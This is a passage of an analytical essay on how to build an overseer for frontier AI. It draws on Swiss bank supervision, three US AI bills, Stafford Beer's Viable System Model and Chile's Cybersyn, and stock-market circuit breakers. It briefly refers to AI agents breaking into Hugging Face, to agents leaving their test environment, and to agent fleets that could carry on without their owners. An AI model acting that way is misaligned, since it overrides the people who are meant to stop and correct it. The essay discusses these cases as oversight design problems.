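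These figures are good evidence that FINMA was active, but weaker evidence that it had nothing left to try. FINMA's own list of lessons includes changes it could make without a new law. It plans to check more closely whether stabilisation measures are ready to use, analyse risks from poor strategy more systematically, and impose and disclose extra capital charges where necessary, though it adds that some of this may need new rules. It had also approved a recovery plan, but some of the plan's measures could not be carried out as planned during the crisis, which is the same problem as an untested stop.

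FINMA did have the drastic power to restructure the bank, and by March 2023 it had prepared to do so, but the authorities judged that a takeover by UBS would be faster and less risky. That may well have been the right decision. It is fairer to criticize FINMA for the years before, when the bank could receive one reprimand after another without changing its behavior. *The Swiss Times* reported that the bank's managers repeatedly resisted FINMA's instructions and asked for lighter regulation (*Finma harshly criticizes former CS management*, 2023).

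The two accounts are consistent if FINMA lacked some powers between the mild and the drastic. Between reprimands and restructuring, it had no power to impose fines. It now wants that power, along with a "senior managers regime", which would make named executives answerable for their areas, and the ability to publish enforcement proceedings regularly. All three would let it put more pressure on managers without closing the bank. But FINMA has an interest in blaming the law for the failure, so its request for more powers should not settle the question.

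The bank also met its capital and liquidity requirements, but still failed once clients lost confidence. FINMA was keeping some quantities within bounds, but its rules did not capture client confidence. More powers alone would not have fixed that. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if a company passed every required test while its staff were losing track of what their AI agents did.

### Three proposals in Congress

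By 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three main proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
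|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Schiff | Rep. Beyer and others |
| Stage | Revised proposal | Introduced in December | Discussion draft |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a model | Developer needs approval | Model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
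| Pace of development | No direct limit | No direct limit | Regulator can require limits on growth in capabilities |

The MONITOR Act would require approval at the best time to control a downloadable model, before anyone else has a copy. It would do less about agents that cause harm during training and testing, as in the July incident. The SAFE AI Act would go further here because its evaluators would also test models before internal use, and the regulator could demand specified levels of human oversight during development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research.

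The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is speed. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the law passed. A developer that finished a model every 60 days would complete nine in that time. Until then, the government could order a halt but would have few of the milder measures that make halts less often necessary.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how legislators might write an emergency power. It defined catastrophic risk partly by scale, as a risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A developer under an emergency order could ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to court. Congress would receive every order. The sponsors have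 since revised the bill, so these details may have changed. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the original as still in committee.

An overseer with the power to block releases also needs enough staff to use it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a different framework, in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, must evaluate models before release but cannot block them. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. Suppose five laboratories each finish a model every 60 days, and one team needs 90 days to evaluate each model. CAISI would need eight teams to keep up, and with four it would miss about half the models. According to the legal think tank LawAI, an earlier proposal known as GAAIA would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. Such funding may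 matter as much as the wording of the power to block releases.

Under these proposals, an overseer could still order a halt that the company has no technical means of carrying out. Representatives Lieu and Moran have introduced a separate bill to require a guaranteed way of shutting AI systems down. That would help, but someone must still have the authority to use it and be willing to do so.

### The case against strong powers

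An overseer with the power to stop models will sometimes stop safe ones. Suppose 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a review stops 90% of those but also 10% of the safe ones. It would stop 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, so about two in three stops would be mistakes. The review would still be worthwhile if letting one dangerous model through did more than about twice as much harm as one mistaken stop. That would usually be true of a short delay when the danger is on the scale of the FRONTIER Act's definition. It might not be true of a permanent ban, which is a reason to make the first stop brief and require better evidence to extend it.

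Lost benefits are harder to count than accidents because nobody can identify the patient a delayed model would have helped. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that hospitals and banks would adopt AI faster if they could show who had checked it. That is plausible for cautious buyers, but Rosenbacke and colleagues admit it will happen only if customers and investors reward companies for answering questions about who checked their AI. Overlapping rules also cost companies money. Discussing another Senate plan, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework* that a federal law should replace the patchwork of state rules. The objection also applies to the three main proposals, since none would override stronger state laws. Replacing those laws would save companies money, but it would leave fewer overseers able to act if the federal one failed.

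Strong powers also give companies more reason to capture the overseer. Supervisors depend on laboratories for access, and people with the right expertise have often worked for one or hope to. The American aviation regulator let Boeing check its own 737 MAX, and two crashes of the plane killed 346 people. Companies may also try to influence what powers the overseer gets. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would arguably have made it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market. The article is an opinion piece about a leaked draft, but it gives good reason to compare companies' public calls for regulation with the text they send to Congress. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose fixed terms, declared interests and a waiting period before supervisors can take jobs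 at laboratories, which would reduce their dependence but not end it.

The objection about concentrated authority is the hardest to answer with better staffing or tests. A government that can halt any model can also punish a company for political reasons or demand favours in return for approval. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic makes this worry more than theoretical, because the same government was Anthropic's customer, quarrelled with it over guardrails, and applied export law to its models. This does not prove that the shutdown was improper, but it does mean that outsiders need to see the reasons for such an order.

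The July version of the FRONTIER Act made its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so they could not have used an export law to avoid the hearing and the court. This addressed part of the problem, but officials could still have given other grounds or cancelled the company's government contracts. An order that lapses after a few weeks unless a court extends it would limit abuse further, since an official who wanted to punish a company would soon have to show a judge some evidence.

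## Organise the oversight body: Beer's model and its trial in Chile

An oversight body with good information and strong powers can still fail if the people who know about a problem can't act on it, as happened in the weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Stafford Beer's Viable System Model sets out which management functions an organisation needs and how they should connect. Chile's government tried the model on its nationalised industries between 1971 and 1973.

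### Five functions

Beer (1989), in *The Viable System Model*, traces the model to 1947, when he was an army psychologist in charge of 180 illiterate soldiers. He began to suspect that the same patterns held for individuals and for the unit as a whole. By "viable" he meant capable of independent existence. He claimed that every viable organisation has five management functions, each necessary and together sufficient. He admitted that he might have arrived at a different number by dividing the work differently.

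A chain of bakeries illustrates all five. Operations includes the work the chain exists to do and the people who manage it locally. Each shop bakes bread and decides how many loaves to make. Coordination stops the shops from getting in each other's way, for example with a timetable for the shared delivery van. Operational managers run the chain as it is now. They agree targets with the shops, divide money among them and step in when one shop endangers the rest. Other people plan for the future by watching for changes such as a new supermarket or a rise in the price of flour. The owners set policy. They decide what the business is for and settle arguments over whether to spend this year's profit on existing shops or future ones.

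Operational managers learn about the shops mainly from the shops' own reports. Beer therefore added an audit channel, through which managers occasionally check the work directly. *A Test of the Viable System Model* (Schwaninger and Scheef, 2016) gives examples ranging from formal audits to "management by wandering around". In the bakery chain, someone from head office might visit a shop unannounced and weigh a few loaves.

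The table below illustrates how the model could apply to a public AI regulator. Nobody has tested it on such a body.

| Part of the model | Beer's number | Possible form in an AI regulator | Likely failure without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1 | Teams that each supervise one developer | Nobody knows any developer well |
| Coordination | 2 | Shared test methods and definitions of an incident | Two teams judge the same behaviour differently |
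| Operational management | 3 | Director who assigns staff and agrees targets | Staff stay with a quiet developer while another is in crisis |
| Audit channel | 3* | Inspectors who recheck raw logs from a sample of cases | Teams' mistakes go unnoticed |
| Future planning | 4 | Group that studies the next generation of models | Tests are out of date when a model arrives |
| Policy | 5 | Board that sets bounds and divides effort between present and future | Urgent work always wins |
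| Algedonic signal | None | Alarm from any evaluator to the official with stop authority | A warning waits in somebody's inbox |

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that the functions do not have to be departments. In a body of six people, one person may handle both coordination and future planning, but nobody should audit a team they also run.

Beer describes what tends to happen when a function is missing. Units that lack coordination fight each other for resources. If nobody plans for the future, the people at the top manage daily operations instead of setting policy, because that is usually where they earned their promotion. When something goes wrong, they get absorbed in a problem they understand and never return to policy. This could easily happen at an AI regulator run by a former evaluator. If the director spends every week on disputed test results, nobody decides how much staff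 time should go to models that do not exist yet.

Beer also wanted the operating units to have a lot of autonomy, since no central office can process enough variety to direct every action. But if, for example, one team quietly gave its developer an exemption that the other teams refused, the director would have good reason to intervene.

Beer's rule was that any viable system contains, and is contained in, a viable system, so the same structure repeats at each level. Each supervision team would need its own ways to coordinate inspectors, check their work and prepare for new models, and the regulator would be an operating unit of the government. One practical benefit is that preparing for the future doesn't fall entirely to a small group at headquarters.

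*Pathways to AGI* extends the nesting downwards, with models inside agents, agents inside platforms and platforms inside institutions. An overseer should be cautious about organising a fleet of agents this way, because a fleet with all five functions could set its own purpose and carry on without its owner, which would make it harder to stop.

Survival is also a low standard for an overseer, because a regulator can last for decades without preventing any harm. Beer knew that an organisation could exist without being effective, and gave universities as an example. A regulator with all five functions still has to show that its essential variables are within bounds.

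### When an alarm should skip the hierarchy

Beer took the word "algedonic" from the Greek for pain and pleasure. A person who burns a hand feels pain at once and pulls it away without deliberating. An algedonic signal similarly alerts people with authority that something is badly wrong before the ordinary hierarchy has summarised the problem. Telukunta and colleagues trace one idea for fleets of AI agents, an escalation route that bypasses normal management, to this part of Beer's model.

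Direct alarms are fast, but they can overwhelm the person who receives them. Suppose a regulator has 50 evaluators, and each raises one false alarm a month. If every alarm goes straight to the director, the director gets about 50 false alarms a month, or more than two every working day, and may start to ignore alarms. Suppose instead that each evaluator's team first has 24 hours to deal with an alarm, and clears 90% of the false ones. Only five false alarms a month then reach the director, but any real emergency that the team can't handle arrives a day late.

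A regulator can use both routes if it decides in advance which alarms are severe enough to go straight to the top. Evidence that agents have left their test environment should probably reach someone with the authority to order a stop immediately, while a missing log field can wait for the team. The evaluator on duty should also be able to use the direct route for problems that are not on the list.

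### What a survey of managers found

For decades, the evidence for Beer's model consisted mostly of case studies, often written by people who had applied it. When Schwaninger and Scheef reviewed this literature, they knew of no published application that had failed. This is weak evidence for the model, because consultants have little reason to write up their failures.

They tried a broader test at a business congress in Klagenfurt, Austria, where they collected 349 completed questionnaires, 261 of them usable. The respondents, mostly senior managers, answered 40 questions about how well developed the functions were in their organisations. They also rated the organisation's culture on scales between opposites such as open and closed, learning and non-learning, or modest and arrogant. The researchers used these culture ratings as a stand-in for viability.

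The coefficients below show how strongly each function was associated with a good culture, after allowing for the other functions and the firm's age and size.

| Function | Coefficient | Prediction of a positive association |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 0.154 | Supported |
| Coordination | 0.206 | Supported |
| Operational management | −0.059 | Rejected |
| Future planning | 0.131 | Supported |
| Policy | 0.238 | Supported |

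The statistical model accounted for 48.5% of the variation in the culture scores. A higher number of strongly developed functions also went with a better culture. Uneven development did not go with a worse culture, although the researchers had expected it to.

On its own, operational management had a positive correlation of about 0.4 with culture, so its result is less damning than it looks. The association turned slightly negative only once the analysis allowed for the other four functions, which tended to be strong in the same firms. It was practically zero among firms with 50 or more people and clearly negative among smaller ones. Small firms may have less need of formal targets and reports, but the survey can't show why the association differed.

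The rejected prediction matters for an oversight body because it leaves the survey with no separate support for audits or alarms, the two parts of the model that bear most directly on oversight. The questions about operational management included one on whether head office had set alarm thresholds for its units. The researchers also had to merge the audit questions into this function because they could not separate the two statistically. This may be partly because the audit questions covered sports outings and shared lunches as well as internal audits.

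There is also a problem with asking the same managers about both sides of the comparison. A manager who feels good about the company may rate everything highly. Suppose that the functions have no real effect on culture, but that this general feeling accounts for a share *s* of the variation in every score. Five functions would then still appear to explain a share of the variation in culture equal to

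5s² / (1 + 4s).

If *s* is a half, this comes to about 42%, not far below the survey's 48.5%. If *s* is a quarter, it comes to about 16%. So general feeling probably doesn't explain the whole result, but could have inflated it a good deal.

Culture is a doubtful measure of viability, because an arrogant company can outlast a friendly, modest one. The researchers also tried three financial measures covering the previous three years, with inconclusive results. They surveyed no organisations that had already failed, so they could not test whether the five functions are necessary or sufficient for survival. In 212 organisations, no function scored above 3 on a five-point scale, yet all 212 were still operating. Beer might have replied that these organisations would not survive much longer, but testing that would require following them for years.

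Schwaninger and Scheef conclude that the survey strongly corroborates the model. They suggest that operational management is as important as ever but now takes forms their questions didn't cover, such as virtual teams. They may be right, but if they count successful predictions as support for the model and blame failed ones on the questionnaire, it is hard to see what result would count against the model. The survey is better read as modest evidence that well-managed organisations also have cultures that their managers like.

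### Cybersyn in Chile

The Chilean project tested Beer's ideas in real institutions under difficult conditions. Salvador Allende became president in 1970 with a programme of democratic socialism, and by the end of 1971 his government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other companies. The managers it appointed varied greatly in competence, partly because the governing parties divided the posts equally among themselves. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, an engineer at the state development agency, asked Beer for help, and Beer arrived that November. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006), the main history of the project, draws on archives and interviews with participants.

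The project, which the team named Cybersyn, had four parts:

| Part | Intended use | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Telex network | Carry data daily between nationalised firms and the government | The only part in regular use |
| Forecasting software | Detect unusual changes in production and raise alarms | Produced results from March 1972, but staff bypassed the alarm procedure |
| Economic simulator | Try out policies before adopting them | Stayed experimental |
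| Operations room | Let officials study the data and decide together | Prototype finished in December 1972 but never went into operation |

The equipment was modest even for its time. Telex machines send typed messages over a communications line, and Medina recounts in *Project Cybersyn* that the state telecommunications company had 400 of them in storage. The team shared one mainframe computer with other users. Early reports described control in real time, but each firm could send its data only once a day, and the team was frustrated by having to keep reminding managers to send it.

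Engineers visited the factories, drew flowcharts of production and picked about five important quantities to track in each, including absenteeism as a sign of social unease. The software discarded readings within the normal range and checked the rest for the start of a trend. This filtering reduced the variety that reached officials.

When a reading was abnormal, an algedonic signal was supposed to go first to the manager of the affected firm, who had a set time to fix the problem. If the manager failed, the signal would pass to the committee for the whole industry, and then further up. Beer called the choice of these recovery times "designing freedom", because a longer period gave the firm more independence and a shorter one brought help sooner.

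The system worked differently in practice. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean software team, told Medina that his office received the firms' data every afternoon, ran it through the computer and sent the results to the development agency's telex room. It did not notify the firms' managers first. The software could still detect a problem, but the step meant to protect local autonomy was missing.

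### The strike of October 1972

The network's best-known success came from an unplanned use. In October 1972, truck owners began a national strike against the government, and shopkeepers, professionals and others joined them. Flores set up an emergency centre with 20 telex machines, which handled about 2,000 messages a day. Officials used the messages to find out which roads were open, where fuel and raw materials were short, and which trucks they could still use. An energy official later credited the network with coordinating 200 trucks with loyal drivers while 40,000 drivers were on strike.

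The forecasting software could report only on quantities that engineers had chosen beforehand, which did not include blocked roads, whereas a telex operator could type anything. The network also carried instructions back, so an official who learned of a shortage could send a truck. The strike is a reason for an AI regulator to have open-ended reports go to someone who can respond to them.

The evidence that the network helped is fairly good, but it comes from people who worked on the project or in the government. How much it helped is harder to judge, because Allende also brought three senior military officers into his cabinet as part of the settlement that ended the strike. There was no comparable strike without a telex network, so nobody can tell whether the government would have survived with telephones and radios alone.

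### Faster information and limited means of action

After the strike, officials combined data from across the country into a daily report for the president. According to Medina, its figures were several days old, whereas economic statistics had previously taken six months to collect. This was a large improvement for a government with one shared mainframe. By May 1973 the system included, to some degree, 26.7% of the nationalised firms, and these firms brought in half of the sector's revenue.

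Faster data did not produce an equally fast response. Espejo, who directed the project in Chile, recalls in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* (2022) that data arrived after a few days, which the team called "almost real time". In *Stafford Beer y URUCIB*, Ganón, who later led a similar project in Uruguay, puts the full cycle at up to two weeks or more. It ran from a factory's report, through punched cards and the mainframe, to the planners and back to the factory. Ganón was not part of the Chilean team, but the two accounts are compatible because Espejo gives the age of the data and Ganón gives the length of the whole cycle.

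An AI regulator that bought a live data feed would still wait an average of about 45 days to act on a finding if only its board could order a response and the board met every three months.

The government also lacked ways to deal with many of its problems. Cybersyn tracked industrial production, while the country suffered from inflation, shortages, hoarding and a loss of foreign credit. The system held no financial data, and Ganón notes that it also left out farming and copper, Chile's main export. More data would have helped only up to a point, since knowing the price of copper would not have raised it. When the truck owners struck again in August 1973, the network could show which roads were open but couldn't stop attacks on the trucks that used them.

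Beer observed this kind of mismatch in psychiatry, where there were a great many names for mental illnesses but only a handful of treatments, so finer diagnosis did little for the patient.

The operations room had a similar weakness. It had seven chairs in a circle, with screens around them and large buttons for choosing what to display. Espejo reports the criticism that the room had many ways to show information but few ways to send decisions out. He thinks the criticism may have been fair and attributes the weakness to the rush of the project's last months, but he defends the idea behind the room. Designers of AI monitoring centres could ask what staff can stop from inside the centre.

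### New tools for old management

Beer wanted to change who ran the factories as well as how quickly the government learned about them. Workers were supposed to help build models of their own plants and then use the results. He argued that nobody was better qualified to model a plant than someone who had spent their working life there.

It rarely happened. Engineers had instructions to work with committees of workers, but they often talked down to the workers or dealt only with management. Most workers never heard of the system. In April 1973 Tomás Kohn, who modelled textile factories for the project, wrote to Beer that he had not seen a single manager motivated by its central idea. People accepted the work, he said, as long as it provided tools for "a more effective traditional management".

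The project went better in at least one factory. At MADEMSA, which made electrical appliances, the manager said that production figures motivated employees and served as a basis for collective bonuses. But this depended on his support, and the factory dropped the work after he left.

Kohn's letter is strong evidence about how managers received the project, since he was part of the team and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failure. It doesn't prove that the Viable System Model was wrong, because Beer could say that Chile had never adopted it in full, and the planned training for workers had hardly begun. But that defence would excuse almost any disappointing result, since few organisations adopt a management theory in full. A model that works only after everyone has accepted its philosophy is of limited use to an AI regulator that must start with the staff, laws and habits it already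 has.

On 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew the government, and Allende died that day. Officers tried to understand Cybersyn, failed, and dismantled the operations room. The coup ended the experiment after less than two years, before the system was finished, and there was no similar group of firms without the system to compare it with. We can tell from the history which parts people used and for what, but not whether Cybersyn improved Chile's economy or would have done so with more time.

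### The charge that it centralised power

Critics at the time feared that Cybersyn would work and give the government too much control over people. In early 1973 one Chilean magazine compared it to Big Brother, and another announced that the government was controlling people by computer. In Britain, *New Scientist* and *Science for People* accused it of being too centralised and of abusing the population.

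Beer replied that he was making "the maximum effort towards the devolution of power". In his design, the software kept most information away from senior officials, firms had the first chance to solve their own problems, and workers would control the tools. He proposed meters that would let people at home show the government how they felt about a political speech as they watched it. But he accepted part of the charge, and warned in a report of April 1973 that the tools "could become instruments of oppression" if others took the invention apart and used only some of them.

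The charge exaggerated what existed in 1973. The government received a few production figures per factory, at most once a day, which was too little to watch citizens closely. But the charge was reasonable as a warning about where such a system could lead. Data flowed to the capital, most workers did not know about it, and staff had already dropped the procedure that alerted local managers first. The system also appealed to repressive governments of the time, and both Brazil's military regime and South Africa invited Beer to build something similar.

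Beer's reply depended on people using the system as he intended. Medina points out that even the design of the operations room reflected assumptions about who would hold power. Beer expected the men in the chairs to be unable to type, so he wanted large buttons that they could use without a female typist. He said this would make the room suitable for workers, but it left out the women who did clerical work.

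In 1983 the philosopher Werner Ulrich made a broader objection, that the logic of the model incapacitates people and lets others dominate them. Schwaninger and Scheef set this aside because it is a normative argument and their study was empirical. That is reasonable for a survey, but it leaves the objection unanswered. The model has a place at the top for policy but does not determine who should occupy it. Beer often told the story of explaining that part to Allende, expecting the president to see himself there. Allende instead said, "At last, the people." Medina notes that Allende often equated his own leadership with rule by the people, so his answer did not settle who would give the orders.

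An oversight body can deal with part of this problem in its software. Cybersyn's staff were able to stop warning the local managers because the computer worked just as well without that step. A regulator's system could automatically send each non-urgent alarm to the local team, and unlock the underlying records for headquarters only when the team's time runs out. Headquarters would have to state a reason for any earlier access, and an independent auditor could read it. Severe alarms would still go straight to the top. These rules would make a quiet shift of power easier to notice, though a determined government could still change them.

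### Uruguay and later projects

In 1985, after 12 years of military rule in Uruguay, the engineer Víctor Ganón wrote to offer Beer "a second chance in Latin America". Beer replied that he had been waiting 12 years for such a letter. Much like Cybersyn, the resulting system, URUCIB, had a data network, forecasting software and a management centre for the president. It used electronic links instead of punched cards, so the president could learn what had happened the day before.

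The two men disagreed about what to measure. Beer wanted indicators derived only from flowcharts of how organisations worked, as in Chile. Ganón's team also wanted economic and financial data. The president, Julio María Sanguinetti, had his own favourites, including the litres of milk farmers delivered to the national dairy cooperative, bus tickets sold in Montevideo and the amount of cement used. He explained that he was a politician and wanted to know how people felt. Ganón argues, with some justification, that Beer's approach ignored markets and customers. Sanguinetti's indicators are a useful example of letting the person who will act on the information help to choose it.

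After his fourth visit, in late 1987, Beer predicted that the project would take many years. It was ready by August 1988, and Sanguinetti began using it that October. His successor, Luis Alberto Lacalle, came from the opposition and used it throughout his term. Uruguay also supplied the software to Nicaragua, the Argentine presidency and the province of Buenos Aires, and Nicaragua was still using its version in 2005.

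These facts come from the project's own director, and they show that leaders found the system worth keeping, but not that it improved their decisions. Espejo doubts that URUCIB was much of a test of Beer's model. He was impressed by the software and the management centre, but found little in the project about reorganising the government or giving state companies more autonomy. In his view, it became an information system for executives. Kohn had feared much the same outcome in Chile, although this narrower goal was easier to achieve in Uruguay.

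Results elsewhere were mixed. *Beyond Project Cybersyn* summarises a study that counts projects in Uruguay and Colombia as successes and those in Mexico and Venezuela as failures. In Mexico, Beer spent over a year trying to improve food distribution while corrupt officials diverted the money. Venezuela's project collapsed during an economic crisis and violent protests. These cases usefully correct the earlier literature, which lacks reported failures. They also suggest that management structure may matter less than whether officials are honest and the government is stable.

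Projects in Colombia applied Beer's ideas to auditing, education and the monitoring of a presidential anti-poverty programme. According to *Cybernetics and public administration*, a key element in that programme's success was a shift from a top-down approach to one that took account of local priorities. Angela Espinosa, who reported this, had worked on such projects herself, so an outside evaluation would be useful. Still, the finding fits what went wrong in Chile, where the people who knew the factories best had little say in the system.

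A change of leadership is a rough test of whether an organisation depends on one enthusiast. MADEMSA stopped using Cybersyn when its manager left, while URUCIB survived the election of a president from a rival party. An AI oversight body could run this test before a real change of leadership. Its director could hand over to a deputy for a month and be unreachable by phone, and an outside auditor could then check whether the alarms still reached someone who acted on them.

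## Compare the design with automated regulation of markets and welfare

An alarm inside an organisation normally has to reach a person who decides how to respond, but some public systems act without that person. American exchanges stop trading automatically when prices fall too far. From 2016 to 2019, the Australian government used software to claim back welfare payments in a scheme known as Robodebt. Both systems acted far faster than officials could. The trading halts have mostly worked, but under Robodebt the government unlawfully demanded money from more than 400,000 people.

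### The case for regulating by algorithm

In algorithmic regulation, computers gather data, compare it with a standard, and trigger or recommend a response. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly argued for it in 2013 in "Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation," a chapter of *Beyond Transparency*. His examples include spam filters and the electronics that adjust a car's fuel mixture. He thinks such systems succeed because their designers understand the outcome they want, measure it in real time, use rules to adjust the system as data arrives, and periodically check whether the rules are right.

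O'Reilly complained that government rarely works this way. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had software to flag hedge funds whose results looked too good, but each flag then led to a long investigation. Google, by contrast, quickly changes its rules for everyone when it finds a new kind of spam. O'Reilly wanted laws to set goals, rights and limits, and regulators to revise the detailed rules as programmers revise code. He thought agencies should start to automate an intervention once they knew it worked.

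Any automated system of regulation sets a standard, gathers information and changes behaviour. The standard can be fixed or adaptive, the information can describe the past or predict the future, and the computer can act by itself or advise a person. These choices give eight possible forms. Trading halts combine a fixed standard, past prices and automatic action. Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, took almost the same form, so this classification can't explain why it turned out so much worse.

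The critic Evgeny Morozov objects to algorithmic regulation as a whole, which P2P Foundation's *Evgeny Morozov on the dangers of Algorithmic Regulation* describes as a "technocratic utopia of politics without politics" that treats conflict as something more data will resolve. In an essay quoted in P2P Foundation's *Open Data and the Future of Civic Innovation*, Morozov also sees in it the cybernetic principle behind Beer's work in Chile, without the socialism. His objection is stronger for welfare than for trading halts, because hardly anyone wants shares in a sound company to sell for a penny, but people disagree about how many wrongful accusations a government may risk to recover an overpayment.

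### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, share prices were already falling because of worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. a fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to the regulators' joint report, summarised in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the company's software was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, at any price. The sale took 20 minutes, while an earlier one of the same size had taken the company more than five hours.

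The software in effect used trading volume as its sensor for how much buyers could absorb. But high-frequency traders, whose software trades in fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts and added only about 200 to their holdings. Software following a rule to sell 9% of volume would sell about 2,400 more contracts in response to those trades alone, twelve times the number the traders had added.

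By 2:45:28 the E-mini had lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and outstanding offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The exchange's owner, CME Group, told Congress that the price rose from about 1,056 to 1,097 in the three minutes after trading resumed.

The pause probably interrupted the loop for long enough to let buyers return, though the price might have recovered anyway. It did not work by removing the seller, as the fund company sold more than half of its contracts afterwards. A committee that advised the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but could be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

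Pauses then helped cause a separate crisis in individual shares. Trading firms had each programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check the data. Many systems stopped at about the same time, and a significant number of firms then withdrew from the market. With few buyers left, some sell orders met placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, and shares sold for a penny. After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

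In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, SEC official Berman (2010) compared this to a stadium crowd. Everyone can see the field if they all sit or all stand, but not if half sit and half stand. AI companies could create a similar problem by building separate automatic stops for agents that depend on each other's services.

Berman also said that futures trading took a few weeks to reconstruct because it all ran through one exchange, while share trading took three months because every exchange kept its records in a different format. The pause came within minutes of the trouble starting, but regulators took almost five months to publish a full explanation.

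### Price limits and a stale sensor

Regulators responded with a five-minute pause for any large company's shares that moved 10% within five minutes. In 2013 a more precise system, called limit up-limit down, began to replace it. The system averages a share's price over the previous five minutes and forbids trades outside a percentage band around that average (Moise and Flaherty, 2017, *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*). If the average is $100 and the band is 5%, trades must take place between $95 and $105. When the best quotes reach the edge of the band, traders have 15 seconds to bring them back. If they don't, the exchange pauses trading for five minutes and reopens with an auction.

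The bands let many brief price moves pass without a halt. Larger stocks had fewer pauses than before, while smaller ones had more. Moise and Flaherty used cancelled trades as a proxy for obviously mistaken ones and found no overall reduction compared with the simpler pauses.

A separate breaker covers the whole market. Under rules in force since 2012, it stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. On 24 August 2015, fears about China's economy set off heavy selling. According to the SEC staff's summary, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 had fallen 7.8% by 9:35 a.m., but the official index never showed a fall of more than 5.2%, so the breaker did not trigger.

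The cause was a sensor that gave out-of-date readings. Many shares on the New York Stock Exchange opened late that morning, and until they did, the index used their closing prices from the previous Friday. Suppose every share has fallen 8%, but shares that make up 40% of the index have not opened. The index then shows a fall of 0.6 × 8 = 4.8%. It would not show a 7% fall until shares making up 87.5% of its value had opened.

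The limits on individual securities triggered 1,278 halts. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of these were in just 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares. Some halts probably prolonged the trouble. The price limits slowed the funds' recovery, and reopening auctions on one exchange left many orders unfilled, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*.

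Halts may also spread disruption to other markets. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) covers 462 funds with traded options, which are contracts to buy or sell later at a set price. Options on the funds that halted spent longer without firm quotes than options on the other funds, even excluding the halts themselves. But the halted funds were also the most troubled, so the halts may not have been the cause.

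### Four halts in March 2020

The market-wide breaker triggered four times as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. These figures come from the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021):

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
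| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

At each halt, more than 9,000 securities stopped trading promptly, and every share in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the halt's end. The Chicago exchange did not receive the automatic halt messages, so its staff listened for the announcement on a conference call and stopped futures trading by hand about a minute late. The call was the slowest part of the loop, and roughly 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime.

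The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without causing harm. Its members were exchanges and trading firms, which had reason to want a favourable verdict, and they had no comparable days without a halt. The group also concluded that price swings settled at January's levels, but the detailed analysis shows this mainly for exchange-traded products. Other securities settled at the higher level typical of that spring. There is good evidence that the halt mechanism worked, but weaker evidence that it calmed the market.

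A circuit breaker could also make a fall worse if traders rush to sell before it stops them. Economists call this the magnet effect. In October 1997, after a first halt of 30 minutes, the market took 24 minutes to fall to the next trigger, which closed it for the day. Many people in the industry thought the closeness of the two triggers and the threat of closure had added to the selling. An advisory group later cited signs of a similar rush in China.

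The evidence from March 2020 suggests the opposite. On 11 March the index fell 6.07%, short of the 7% trigger, and then rose, and none of the four halts that month was followed by a second at 13%. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The WFE represents exchanges, so it is not neutral, but its finding makes sense because a trader has much less reason to rush ahead of a 15-minute pause than ahead of a closure until the next day. The 20% trigger, which closes the market until the next day, is still untested.

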